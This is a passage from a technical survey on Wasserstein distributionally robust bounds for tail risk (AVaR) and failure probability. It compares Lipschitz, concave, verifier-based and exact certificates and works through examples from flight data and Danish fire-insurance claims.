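| Global Lipschitz constant | Yes, if the constant is not too low | Mean loss and AVaR |
| First-order approximation from gradients | No | Mean loss |
| Concave certificate | Yes | Mean loss |
| Slope limits from a network verifier | Yes, if they really limit the slope | Mean loss |
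| Convex program for piecewise affine scores | Yes, and exact | Mean loss |
| Convex program for quadratic scores | Yes, and exact | AVaR |

### The 2018 certificate

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) introduced the first sound option for neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They trained networks on perturbed versions of the training data, choosing each perturbation to maximise the loss minus a penalty for distance from the original example. Their method fixes the penalty's weight instead of the Wasserstein radius, and it works for smooth losses.

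Smoothness can remove the false peaks. Suppose the Wasserstein order is 2, distance is straight-line, and the slope of the score changes by at most M per unit of distance. If λ is greater than M/2, subtracting the penalty λd² curves the function downward more than the score can curve it upward, so ℓ(y) − λ d(x, y)² is concave in y and has only one peak. Gradient ascent will then approach the global maximum. If it stops slightly early, at a point where the slope is s, the true peak is at most s²/(4λ − 2M) higher, so adding that amount keeps the bound sound.

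Whether such a high penalty still gives a useful bound depends on the radius. For a score with a slope of about 1, the best penalty at order 2 is √β/(2δ). With δ = 0.002 and β = 0.01 this is 25, so gradient ascent finds the best bound whenever M is below 50. With M = 200 the tester has to set the penalty just above 100, and the added term rises from 0.02 to about 0.04. At a radius of 0.1 the best penalty is only 0.5, and M would have to be below 1 for gradient ascent to find the best bound. This fits the claims of Sinha and colleagues, who promise "moderate levels of robustness" and report that their method matches or beats heuristic defences for imperceptible perturbations.

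Their certificate bounds the mean loss, but the penalized scores do not depend on β, so a tester can bound AVaR by averaging only the worst 1% of them in step 3. The smoothness condition is harder to meet for the tail. At δ = 0.002 the best penalty is 250 for the mean and 25 for the worst 1%, so M could be ten times as large for the mean. Networks built from the popular ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, are excluded because the unit's slope jumps at zero, which makes M infinite.

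*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) places Sinha and colleagues at the start of a line of training methods that optimise networks against distributional shift, and itself studies the probability of misclassification. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) bounds the mean loss on adversarially perturbed test inputs, and the probability that the bound fails falls exponentially with sample size. It also finds that robustness to perturbations of a given size at test time typically requires training against larger ones. Other researchers have looked for certificates that do not require smoothness.

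### From a mean-loss certificate to AVaR

Most of these certificates bound the worst-case mean, but the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula can generally convert them into bounds on the conditional value-at-risk. The tester replaces the harm score with its excess over a threshold u, certifies the worst-case mean of that excess, divides by β and adds u. The u that gives the tightest bound is usually close to the value-at-risk.

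In the earlier example, the worst 100 of 10,000 test inputs all score 0.20, with L = 1, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.002. At u = 0.20, the mean excess over u on the test set is zero. The excess is no steeper than the score itself, so a Lipschitz certificate limits the worst-case mean excess to Lδ = 0.002. Dividing by β = 0.01 and adding u gives 0.40, the same as the closed form at order 1.

At order 2 the same steps still give 0.40, although the closed form gives 0.22. The conversion is sound, but it makes the added term ten times larger because the mean-loss certificate allows the excess to rise with slope 1 everywhere, while the excess is flat for the 99% of cases below u. The dual form avoids this because it evaluates each test input separately. With a slope of 1, every penalised score at order 2 is at most ℓ(x) + 1/(4λ), and minimising 1/(4λ) + λδ²/β over λ gives an added term of exactly δ/√β =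 0.02.

### A Lipschitz constant of 50

A global Lipschitz constant L makes the inner search trivial. At order 1, once the penalty per unit of distance reaches L, moving an input can't raise its score by more than the penalty, so each penalized score equals the original score and the closed form follows. A good L is hard to find. For deep networks, Chu notes, L is often estimated layer by layer. The tester bounds how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiplies the bounds.

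The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.2, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 5. The layers stretch differences by factors of at most 10 and 5, so the product is 50. But the second layer undoes the first, so the network returns both features unchanged and its true constant is 1.

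For the test set with a nominal AVaR of 0.20, a constant of 1 gives a bound of 0.40. A constant of 50 gives

0.20 + 50 × 0.002/0.01 = 10.2

on a scale that ends at 1. The bound is vacuous, even though the network is no more sensitive than before. With L = 50 the radius would have to be below 0.00016 for the bound to say anything, compared with 0.008 for L = 1.

In a real network the tester may know that the slope is at most 1 only near the test inputs. The closed form can't use this local value, because it needs a limit that holds wherever a shift can reach. The dual form can use local knowledge safely. Suppose the slope is at most 1 within a distance of 0.5 of every test input, and nothing is known beyond that except that scores never exceed 1. Set the price to 1.6. Short moves gain at most 1 per unit and cost 1.6, so they don't pay. Longer moves reach a score of at most 1 and cost at least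 0.8, which leaves at most 0.2. The AVaR of the priced scores is therefore still 0.20, and the bound is

0.20 + 1.6 × 0.002/0.01 = 0.52

If the local slope limit held out to a distance of 0.8 instead of 0.5, a dual multiplier of 1 would be enough and the bound would be 0.40. A good local slope limit can therefore give nearly as tight a bound as a good global one, provided it holds for some distance around every test input, including the harmless ones.

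### Why gradients are not enough

Measuring the slope at the test inputs themselves takes much less computation, since one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the score. At order 2, the first-order approximation to the worst-case mean is the nominal mean plus δ times the root-mean-square slope over the test set. For AVaR, it is the nominal AVaR plus δ/√β times the root-mean-square slope over the tail cases only.

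Chu points out that this approximation holds only as the radius shrinks to zero and that it is not an upper bound. It can be too low, as with the rainfall score that stayed at zero up to 5 mm/h and then rose by 1 per millimetre. If every test scene is dry, every gradient is zero and the approximation adds nothing, yet at order 2, with δ = 1 mm and β = 0.1, the true worst case is 0.5. At order 1 the worst case is 10δ however small the radius is, and the gradients at the test inputs are still zero. The approximation can also be too high. On a scale that ends at 1, a score of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, even if its slope is 50.

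Gradients help find attacks and identify inputs that deserve a closer look, but they can't justify an upper bound on the harm.

### Concave certificates

Chu's concave certificate is sound, like the Lipschitz bound, but it also accounts for scores that level off. Both bound the growth rate, which is the most the score can rise within a distance t of any test input. The Lipschitz bound covers the growth rate with a straight line through zero, while the concave certificate uses the lowest concave curve C(t) that covers it, which can flatten as t grows. For Wasserstein distance of order 1, the worst-case mean is at most the nominal mean plus C(δ). This holds because C is concave, so its average value over many moves is at most its value at the average distance moved.

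To carry this over to AVaR, we can use the argument from the last section that the cases in the final tail have moved by at most δ/β on average at order 1. The same property of concave curves then gives

worst-case AVaR ≤ nominal AVaR + C(δ/β)

This is never worse than dividing C(δ) by β, and it can be better because the curve may flatten before δ/β.

The growth rate of a whole network is usually too hard to compute, so Chu bounds it layer by layer. The result is tighter than the Lipschitz bound for units such as Tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. For a single Tanh unit with slope at most 1, C(t) is 2 tanh(t/2), so an average move of 1 adds 0.92 instead of the Lipschitz bound's 1, and an average move of 2 adds 1.52 instead of 2. These reductions are modest given that the output range is only 2, although they can build up over several layers. ReLU units and linear layers get no reduction,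 because their concave curve is the Lipschitz line itself. The growth rate is a maximum over all test inputs, so a single input beside a steep step can raise the certificate for the whole set.

Chu tested the mean-loss version on a small network, with two layers of 16 Tanh units, trained to predict the travel time to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 random points on the road network. For radii up to 0.001, the concave certificate was lower than the Lipschitz one and less volatile during training than the gradient approximation. All three rose as the training loss fell, so the network became more sensitive as its fit improved. A radius of 0.001 is larger than it sounds, because the ground metric multiplied differences in travel time by only 0.0001, and a shift of that size could therefore change every recorded time by 10 units. Chu didn't compare the certificates with an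 attack, so the experiment doesn't show how far any of them lies above the true worst case.

### Using a network verifier

Gokavarapu and colleagues propose taking L from a network verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Their theorem bounds the mean loss at order 1 by the nominal mean plus the product of δ, the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, and the verifier's upper bound on the slope of the network. They assume that the shift doesn't change the correct answer to a given input.

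Many verifiers use relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a simpler shape that contains it. Suppose the input to a unit lies between −1 and 3. The relaxed unit may output anything from the true value up to a straight line that runs from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows up to 0.75. These errors accumulate across layers, so the bound may be loose, but it is never too low. For a fixed number of passes through the network, computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights. An exact verifier must determine whether each ambiguous unit is on or off, and in the worst case 40 such units produce about a trillion combinations.

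The paper's two worked examples are small. One derives the bound for a linear predictor with a single feature, and the other describes how to compute it for a ReLU network with 12,000 weights (50 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs).

The tester needs a verifier that bounds the slope directly. Gokavarapu and colleagues suggest that a limit on the slope can instead be derived from a verifier's limits on the highest and lowest outputs in a region, by dividing by the region's radius. This is false in general. The function 0.01 sin(10,000x) varies by only 0.02, yet its slope reaches 100. An L derived this way could be far too small, which would make the bound unsound.

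Limits on the output are still useful if they go into the dual form as they are. Suppose a verifier proves, for every test input, that the score is at most 0.25 within a distance of 0.1 and at most 0.5 within a distance of 0.5. Beyond that it can reach 1. At order 1 and a price of 1.25, the priced score is at most the largest of three numbers:

- 0.25 for moves of up to 0.1, which may cost almost nothing
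- 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.1 = 0.375 for moves between 0.1 and 0.5
- 1 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.375 for longer moves

With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.002, the bound is 0.375 + 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.625. This calculation doesn't require a slope, and it remains sound even if the score has tiny, steep ripples. Using more rings around each test input would tighten the bound but require more calls to the verifier.

### Scores with exact solutions

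For some families of scores, a formula or a convex program solves the inner search, and the computed bound equals the true worst case. Al Taha and Bitar's result covers quadratic scores at order 2 and applies directly to AVaR. The closed form with L doesn't apply to quadratic scores because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The simplest case is the squared error x² of a single number. If λ is greater than 1, the highest value of y² − λ(y − x)² is λx²/(λ − 1). If λ is below 1, the square outgrows the charge and the supremum is infinite. Putting the finite value into the dual form and minimising over λ gives

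worst-case AVaR = (√(nominal AVaR) + δ/√β)²

With a nominal AVaR of 4, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound is (2 + 1)² = 9, and the optimal Lagrange multiplier is 3. At β = 1, the formula matches one that Chu and colleagues study for the mean of losses that are powers of simpler functions.

Al Taha and Bitar use their result to choose a predictor as well as to evaluate one. They forecast the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in the market run by PJM, a US grid operator, using affine predictors (weighted sums of the features plus a constant). They trained the predictors on May and June 2013 and tested them on July, which had larger price spikes. At β = 0.01 and every radius from 0.00001 to 100,000, the predictor trained for worst-case AVaR had a lower AVaR in July than the one trained for worst-case mean squared error. It was slightly less accurate on ordinary days. The evidence about tails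 is thin because the training period has 61 days and the test period has 31, so the worst 1% is less than one day in either period and AVaR reduces to the error on the single worst day. Al Taha and Bitar name neural networks as a direction for future research.

Piecewise affine functions are more relevant to networks, because a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows that the worst-case mean of a score can be found by solving a finite convex program if the score is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. A linear program is enough if the score is a maximum or minimum of affine functions and the metric either adds up the absolute differences between features or takes the largest of them. Earlier methods relied on global optimisation and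 couldn't guarantee finding the worst case.

When the score ℓ is a maximum of affine pieces, the program extends easily to AVaR. The excess over u is the larger of ℓ − u and zero, so it has the same form with one more piece, and u becomes another variable to optimize. In principle the method also applies to ReLU networks, since any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces is a maximum of minimums of affine functions, and each of those minimums is concave. But the number of pieces can double with every ambiguous unit, so the exact program soon becomes too large to solve. It is practical for a small model or for a simple harm score on a few measured features.

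Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also obtain a linear program for a score that is 1 inside a region with flat sides and 0 outside it. This score has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the boundary, but its worst case is still computable because it depends on the test inputs only through their distances from the region.

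## A predictor that passes or fails: bounding the probability of failure

Many real harms either happen or don't, such as a car running a stop sign or an answer containing working instructions for a weapon. We score these 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. We call the inputs that score 1 failing inputs, and write q for their total probability. Such a score has no finite Lipschitz constant, so we replace L with the distance from each test input to the nearest failing input.

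### From a tail average to a probability

If q is smaller than β, the worst β share of cases contains all the failures and some harmless cases, so it averages q/β. If q is β or more, the tail consists entirely of failures and averages 1. For a yes/no harm, then:

AVaR = the smaller of 1 and q/β

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the same result. Between u = 0 and u = 1, its expression is u + q(1 − u)/β. This is linear in u, so the minimum is the smaller of the two endpoint values, q/β at u = 0 and 1 at u = 1.

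AVaR never falls as q rises, so the distribution in the ball with the highest failure probability also has the highest AVaR. We can therefore bound q over the ball and then divide by β. q is also worth reporting, because at β = 0.01 a model that fails on 1% of inputs and one that fails on half of them both have an AVaR of 1.

### Moving the nearest inputs first

At order 1, the adversary gains the same amount from every input it pushes into the failing region, since the score always rises from 0 to 1. Only the distances differ. The best plan is to start with the inputs closest to failure and continue until the transport budget runs out. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove this in great generality and apply it to the probability that an insurer's reserves run out. For a finite test set, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven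 Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, write the worst case as a simple procedure:

1. Find the distance from each of the N test inputs to the nearest failing input. Inputs that already fail have distance 0.
2. Sort the inputs by this distance.
3. Move them to their nearest failing inputs in that order, until the total distance reaches N × δ.
4. If the budget covers only part of the last move, move that fraction of the input's probability.

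Take a test set of 10,000 inputs. Ten of them (0.1%) fail, 90 (0.9%) lie at distance 0.5 from failure, and the remaining 9,900 lie at distance 5. With δ = 0.002 the total budget is 20 units of distance, enough to move 40 of the 90 nearby inputs. The worst case has 50 failures, or 0.5%. Other radii give:

| Radius δ | Share of inputs moved | Worst-case failure probability | Worst-case AVaR at β = 0.01 |
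|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.0045 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.0095 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1 |

The failure probability rises quickly while the adversary still has nearby inputs to use, then ten times more slowly once only distant ones remain. The same distances can also be used to check whether the failure probability stays below a given limit ε. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) shows that it does so throughout the ball exactly when the sum of the εN smallest distances, divided by N, exceeds δ.

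To see that no other plan beats 0.5%, replace the jump with a ramp. Let the ramp score be 1 on failing inputs and fall steadily to 0 at a distance r from them. It is never below the yes/no score, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/r. The Lipschitz bound for the mean therefore gives

failure probability in deployment ≤ mean ramp score on the test set + δ/r

With r = 0.5 in the example, the ramp score is 1 for the ten failing inputs and 0 for the rest, so the right-hand side is 0.1% + 0.4% = 0.5%. The adversary's plan attains this bound, so 0.5% is the exact worst-case probability of failure. Minimising the right-hand side over r gives Blanchet and Murthy's dual formula, in which λ = 1/r is the penalty per unit of distance.

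Real distances rarely fall into two clumps. Suppose a driving model fails in rain of 10 mm/h or more. No test scene is that wet, but 1% of scenes are within 1 mm/h of the limit, spread evenly over that range. A radius of 0.002 mm/h is then just enough to move every scene above about 9.37 mm/h to the limit, so the worst-case failure probability is 0.63%, the share of test scenes above that level. In Blanchet and Murthy's general result, when the distances are spread smoothly, the worst-case probability of failing equals the nominal probability of lying in a suitably enlarged failing region.

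The enlargement is not proportional to the radius. In the rainfall case, the worst-case probability is √(0.02 × δ), so making the radius a hundred times smaller only cuts that probability to a tenth. The worst-case probability of a yes/no harm is very sensitive to small shifts when test inputs lie right up against the failing region.

At higher orders, the adversary still moves the nearest inputs first, but the distance moved, raised to the power p and averaged over all the probability, can be at most δᵖ. In the example with 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.002, the adversary can move only 0.0016% of the probability at order 2, and none at order infinity, because no harmless input lies within 0.002 of failure. At order infinity, the worst-case failure probability is the adversarial risk at distance δ, which is the share of test inputs that have a failing input within that distance.

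A tester may also want to limit different kinds of change, such as rain and darkness, separately. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the worst-case probability result to several transport budgets at once.

A popular shortcut replaces the yes/no score with a margin, which measures how far each case is beyond a safety limit and is negative for safe cases. It then requires the AVaR of the margin at β to be at most zero. This guarantees that no more than a share β of cases fails, but it can be needlessly strict, because even very rare failures can raise the AVaR above zero if they are far beyond the limit. Chen and colleagues show that decisions chosen this way can be far worse than those from the exact calculation.

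### A simpler bound from Markov's inequality

The nearest-first calculation needs a distance for every test input that the adversary might move. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove a bound that needs only the adversarial risk at one distance R, which the tester is free to choose:

failure probability in deployment ≤ adversarial risk at distance R + δ/R

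The proof takes any deployment distribution in the order-1 ball and a plan that moves each test input x to a deployment input y, with a mean distance of at most δ. Whenever y fails, one of two things must hold:

- The move was no longer than R. Then x has a failing input within R, and the probability of this is at most the adversarial risk at R.
- The move was longer than R. If a share s of the moves are longer than R, they alone contribute at least s × R to the mean distance, so s is at most δ/R. This step is Markov's inequality.

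Adding the two probabilities gives the bound. The argument requires no assumptions about the model or the metric, and it works the same way at order p, with (δ/R)ᵖ in place of δ/R. Campi and colleagues took this part of the proof from *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022), which studied decisions based on data from a drifting source. That paper's guarantee covered only decisions that withstand every perturbation of the training data within a distance tied to the expected shift, whereas the newer one also covers a model trained in the ordinary way.

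A larger R makes long moves rarer but puts more test inputs within reach of a failure. In the example with 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.002, the trade looks like this:

| R | Adversarial risk at R | δ/R | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 0.49 | 0.1% | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 4.9 | 1% | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.04% | 100% |

The best choice is just below 0.5, which excludes the group at that distance and gives a bound close to the exact worst case of 0.5%. Increasing it from 0.49 to 0.5 almost triples the bound. At β = 0.01, the same increase makes the AVaR bound vacuous, up from 0.51.

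When distances are evenly spread, the simple bound is somewhat loose at every R. In the rainfall case, the best R is about 0.45 mm/h and gives a bound of 0.89%, while the exact worst case is 0.63%. They differ because the adversarial risk counts every input within R in full, while the ramp gives an input halfway to its edge a score of only one half, since the adversary must use some budget to make that input fail.

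### Bounding adversarial risk without a test set

Adversarial risk is a probability under the evaluation distribution, so a tester has to estimate it from data. Usually, the tester sets aside a test set and finds the fraction of its inputs that have a failing input within distance R. Campi and colleagues show that, for some models, the tester can also use the training data.

The main case is support vector regression, which fits a curve and draws a band around it. The model fails when the true value falls outside the band. Training favors a narrow band and a gentle slope, with a penalty for each training point outside the band. A robust version also applies the penalty when the band misses any of a few perturbed copies of a training point.

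After training, one counts the training points that meet at least one of these conditions:

- A point within the allowed perturbation of the training point lies outside the band.
- The training point, or one of the perturbed copies used in training, lies on the edge of the band or outside it.

The total is the adversarial complexity. If we removed any uncounted training point and trained again, we would get exactly the same band. The band therefore doesn't depend on that point, so the point can serve as evidence about new data almost as if it came from a separate test set. Points on the edge must count even though they are inside, because they helped determine the band, and leaving them out of the count would make an overfitted band look safer than it is.

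For N training points and a complexity of s, the theorem gives upper and lower limits on adversarial risk that hold at a chosen confidence level for any data distribution. Both limits approach s/N as N grows, and the margin around s/N shrinks roughly in proportion to √s/N. Raising the confidence level widens the limits only slightly, because they depend on the logarithm of the permitted chance of error. A tester can therefore try thirty values of R and keep the lowest bound, provided that each is allowed a thirtieth of the permitted chance of error.

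The method depends on convex training, where removing an inactive constraint doesn't change the optimum. Neural network training lacks this property. Campi and colleagues point to recent theory for non-convex problems and expect it to extend their results to classifiers trained by minimising errors. For now, the separate test set is the safer option for neural networks.

### Stalling aircraft and shifted trajectories

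Campi and colleagues tried the complexity count on flight data from NASA's Langley Research Center. Loss of control in flight is the largest category of fatal accident for commercial jets, and NASA studied it with a remotely piloted, twin-turbine aircraft at 5.5% scale. In each of 16 nominally identical flights, the aircraft raised its nose until it stalled and then recovered, but the flights varied considerably. The task was to predict the lift coefficient from the angle of attack and the sideslip angle.

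The researchers drew 1,350 training points at random from the first 12 flights and kept the other four for testing. They took the allowed perturbation to be an ellipsoid around each point, sized from the differences they had found between flights. An ordinary band and a robust band gave these results, at 99.99% confidence:

| | Ordinary band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.127 | 0.150 |
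| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Limits on adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Failures on the four other flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |
| Rough estimate of adversarial risk | 7.6% | 1.36% |

The robust band is 18% wider, and its upper limit on adversarial risk is about a quarter of the ordinary band's. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff if an autopilot will use the band. Both rough estimates fall within the limits, but this is a weak check because adversarial risk depends on whether any point in the ellipsoid fails, and the test flights supply only single points. The researchers multiplied the observed failure rate by four, the number of test flights, as if each flight had supplied one point from the same ellipsoid. They acknowledged that this overestimates the risk in one respect and underestimates it in another, but hoped the two errors would roughly cancel.

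The flight experiment does not test the Wasserstein theorem, because it has no radius δ for the shift between the first 12 flights and the last four. Its ellipsoids also grow with the sideslip angle, whereas the theorem uses balls of a fixed radius R. Campi and colleagues tested the theorem only on artificial data. They drew 500 random points from a disk of radius 1 and took their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A new point fails if it lands outside the hull.

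With δ = 0.001 and the best of 30 values of R, which was 0.023, the bound on the failure probability was 20.9%. The δ/R term accounts for about 4.3 percentage points of this, and the limit on adversarial risk accounts for the rest. Two harmful shifts were constructed for comparison. The first pushed an outer ring of probability to the edge of the disk and gave a failure probability of 7.2%, but it wasted budget on points that were already outside the hull. The second moved only the probability just inside the hull to just outside it and gave 11.8%. This is almost the nearest-first plan, so it should be close to the true worst case. With 2,000 points and δ = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6% and the second shift gave 3.7%. In both runs the bound was about 1.8 times the failure probability under the second shift, a modest gap for a bound that must also hold for other distributions and unlucky samples.

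*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that change over time. The method uses sample trajectories to estimate a region for each time step that should contain the system's state. A trajectory fails if it is outside the region at any time step, so a single failure probability covers all the steps together. The bound on this probability is again the complexity-based limit on adversarial risk plus δ/R.

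In simulation, they fitted balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope) to 1,000 trajectories of a system with two state variables. They then tested the shapes on 3,000 trajectories whose starting states and disturbances had about 5% more spread and slightly different averages. A Wasserstein radius of 0.0243 was large enough to cover the shift. For all three shapes, the observed failure rate stayed below the bound.

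How well this run tests the bound depends on R, which Pantazis and Chong do not report for it. If R was 0.03, the size of the perturbations in their other simulation, δ/R alone would be 0.81, and almost any failure rate would satisfy the bound. They warn that δ/R can grow a great deal under larger shifts unless one retunes R. Both tests of the theorem used simulated data and low-dimensional models, for which one can compute the distance to failure.

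### Measuring the distance to failure

For a band with straight edges, the nearest failing point can be found by solving a small convex program. The flight model's edges were curved, but Campi and colleagues could still find the true minimum distance because the curves were polynomials. For more general models the problem is non-convex, and a search may stop at a failing point that is not the nearest. Campi and colleagues suggest checking a grid of points around each input when analysis fails. With ten grid points per dimension, each input needs 1,000 checks in the three dimensions of the flight data and 10¹⁰⁰ checks if it has 100 features. Even in three dimensions, the grid can miss a small failing region that lies between its points.

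As with graded harms, an attack gives only a lower limit on the worst case, because it may miss the closest failure. In the example with 10,000 inputs, if the attack missed the failures near the 90 vulnerable inputs and recorded those inputs as being at distance 5 from failure, like the rest, the nearest-first calculation would give a worst case of 0.14% instead of 0.5%.

An upper bound on the probability of failure requires distances to failure that are never overestimated. A network verifier can supply them by proving that no input within a certain distance fails. A Lipschitz constant can too, if failure means that a continuous danger score crosses a threshold. An input whose score is 0.2 below the threshold is at least 0.2/L from failure, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the danger score. That distance is 0.2 if L = 1 but only 0.004 if a loose bound puts L at 50, so an inflated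 Lipschitz constant weakens the result as much here as it did for graded harms.

Suppose a verifier can prove only that failures are at least 0.2 away from the 90 vulnerable inputs and at least 2 away from the distant ones. At those distances, moving all 90 would use 18 of the 20 units of budget, and the last 2 units would move one distant input. This gives a sound upper limit of 1.01% on the probability of failure, while attacks that find the failures at distance 0.5 give a lower limit of 0.5%. At β = 0.01, these limits show only that the worst-case AVaR is between 0.5 and 1. The upper limit is vacuous because the AVaR can never exceed 1, even though its true value here is lower.

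The bound with δ/R requires less from the verifier, which only has to decide whether each test input has a failing input within distance R. Any input it can't decide counts as at risk. If it can't decide 0.3% of the inputs at R = 0.49, the bound rises from 0.51% to 0.81%, which is still useful at β = 0.01.

For a large language model, checking for failures within even a single distance of each test prompt takes a lot of computation. If the ground metric counts changed words, a 20-word prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million neighbours at distance 1 and about 475 billion at distance 2. Checking all of them for every test prompt is impossible beyond distance 1, and a sample can miss the failures. A person, or more likely an automatic grader, must also decide whether each new answer is harmful. A grader that overlooks harmful answers makes the failing region look smaller and the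 distances longer, which lowers the computed bound. So without a way to prove that a neighbourhood contains no failures, a tester can use these calculations to get a lower bound on the worst-case probability of failure, but not an upper bound.

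## Fire-insurance losses: the bound as the tail gets rarer

Insurance losses have no upper limit. A fire may cost one million kroner or several hundred million, and an insurer must plan for fires rarer than any in its records. If we treat each claim as a single number, the closed form for an uncapped score applies directly, and worst-case AVaR is the nominal AVaR plus δ/β^(1/p). Both terms grow as β shrinks. Deo finds that when δ stays fixed, the added term grows faster in most cases.

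### Heavy and light tails

The answer depends on how quickly large losses become rare. In a heavy tail, the probability of a loss above x falls roughly like a power of x:

P(loss > x) ≈ constant × x^(−γ)

The exponent γ is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^γ, so a smaller γ means a heavier tail. In a light tail, this probability falls much faster, roughly like exp(−xᵏ), with k = 1 for an exponential distribution and k = 2 for a normal one. If the tail is exponential and one loss in 1,000 exceeds x, only one in a million exceeds 2x. A few common distributions, such as the lognormal, belong to neither class, and Deo's results don't cover them.

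Fire losses have heavy tails. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies 2,167 Danish fire claims from 1980 to 1990, all above one million kroner at 1985 prices. From the largest 5%, those above about 10 million kroner, it estimates a tail index γ of 2.03, so a claim ten times as large is about 107 times as rare. Average value at risk (AVaR) is finite only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the tail has no finite mean.

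### Two growth rates

As β shrinks, nominal AVaR for a heavy tail grows like β^(−1/γ), while the added term grows like β^(−1/p). If γ is greater than p, the added term eventually dominates, and the logarithm of worst-case AVaR grows γ/p times as fast as the logarithm of nominal AVaR. For a light tail, nominal AVaR grows only like a power of ln(1/β), so the ratio of the worst-case logarithm to the nominal one grows without limit.

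Deo illustrates this with two distributions. His heavy-tailed one is a generalized Pareto distribution with shape 1/3 and scale 1, for which P(loss > x) = (1 + x/3)^(−3). The tail index is 3, the reciprocal of the shape, and the nominal AVaR works out at 4.5 × β^(−1/3) − 3. His light-tailed one has P(loss > x) = exp(−x^1.5). With p = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bounds are:

| Tail fraction β | Heavy tail, nominal AVaR | Heavy tail, worst case | Light tail, nominal AVaR | Light tail, worst case |
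|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.9 | 27.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 |
| 0.001 | 42 | 142 | 4.0 | 104 |
| 0.0001 | 94 | 1,094 | 4.7 | 1,005 |
| 0.000001 | 447 | 100,447 | 6.0 | 100,006 |

Making β a thousand times smaller multiplies the heavy tail's nominal AVaR by roughly 10 and the added term by 1,000, or 10³. This is why the ratio of the worst case's logarithm to the nominal AVaR's logarithm tends to 3 as β shrinks. The ratio rises slowly, reaching only 1.54 at β = 0.0001 and 1.89 at β = 0.000001. For the tail fractions people use, the sizes in the table are more informative than the limit.

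Raising the Wasserstein order p slows the growth of the added term. At p = 2, the added term for β = 0.0001 is 10 instead of 1,000, and the limiting ratio is 1.5. If p is above γ, the added term grows more slowly than nominal AVaR and soon becomes negligible by comparison.

The order-1 bound grows so fast because a budget of δ is enough to raise the probability of a very large loss x to about δ/x, however rare such losses were in the data. Birghila and colleagues prove that the worst-case probability of a loss above x falls like δ/x for any reference tail with an index above 1. In the Danish case, a loss ten times larger is 107 times rarer in the fitted model but only ten times rarer in the worst case.

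No single distribution attains this worst case at every x, because the adversary would need the whole budget for each x. For a fixed β, lifting the tail as a block attains the worst-case AVaR, and the lifted tail has the same tail index as the original.

The same problem occurs in electricity planning. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) finds that a Wasserstein ball magnifies the probabilities of rare extreme events so much that planners overinvest in solar, wind and storage capacity. It proposes a set that also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit this magnification, and tests the set on two standard model grids.

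### Do divergence balls do better?

The divergence balls that Deo studies limit the average of a penalty φ(m), where m is the factor by which the probability of a loss changes. For the χ² divergence, the penalty is ½(m − 1)², which grows like m².

Suppose a tail event has a small probability ε under the reference distribution, and the adversary raises it to q, multiplying it by m = q/ε. The average χ² penalty is then about q²/(2ε), so if the penalty can be at most δ, the largest possible q is about √(2δε). Taking the square root of every tail probability halves the tail index. In Deo's heavy-tailed example, the index falls from 3 to 1.5, and the logarithm of worst-case AVaR grows twice as fast as that of nominal AVaR. For a penalty that grows like mʳ, with r above 1, he finds that the ratio of these growth rates is r/(r − 1).

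This ratio doesn't depend on γ, but the result requires γ to be greater than r/(r − 1). Below that threshold, the worst-case AVaR is infinite. The threshold is 2 for the χ² divergence, and the Danish estimate of γ is only slightly higher, at 2.03.

The worst case is much milder for light tails in such a ball. As the tail gets rarer, the worst-case AVaR approaches a fixed multiple of the nominal AVaR, (r/(r − 1))^(1/k). With the χ² divergence, this multiple is 2 for an exponential tail and about 1.41 for a normal tail, whereas the ratio of the Wasserstein bound to the nominal AVaR grows without limit.

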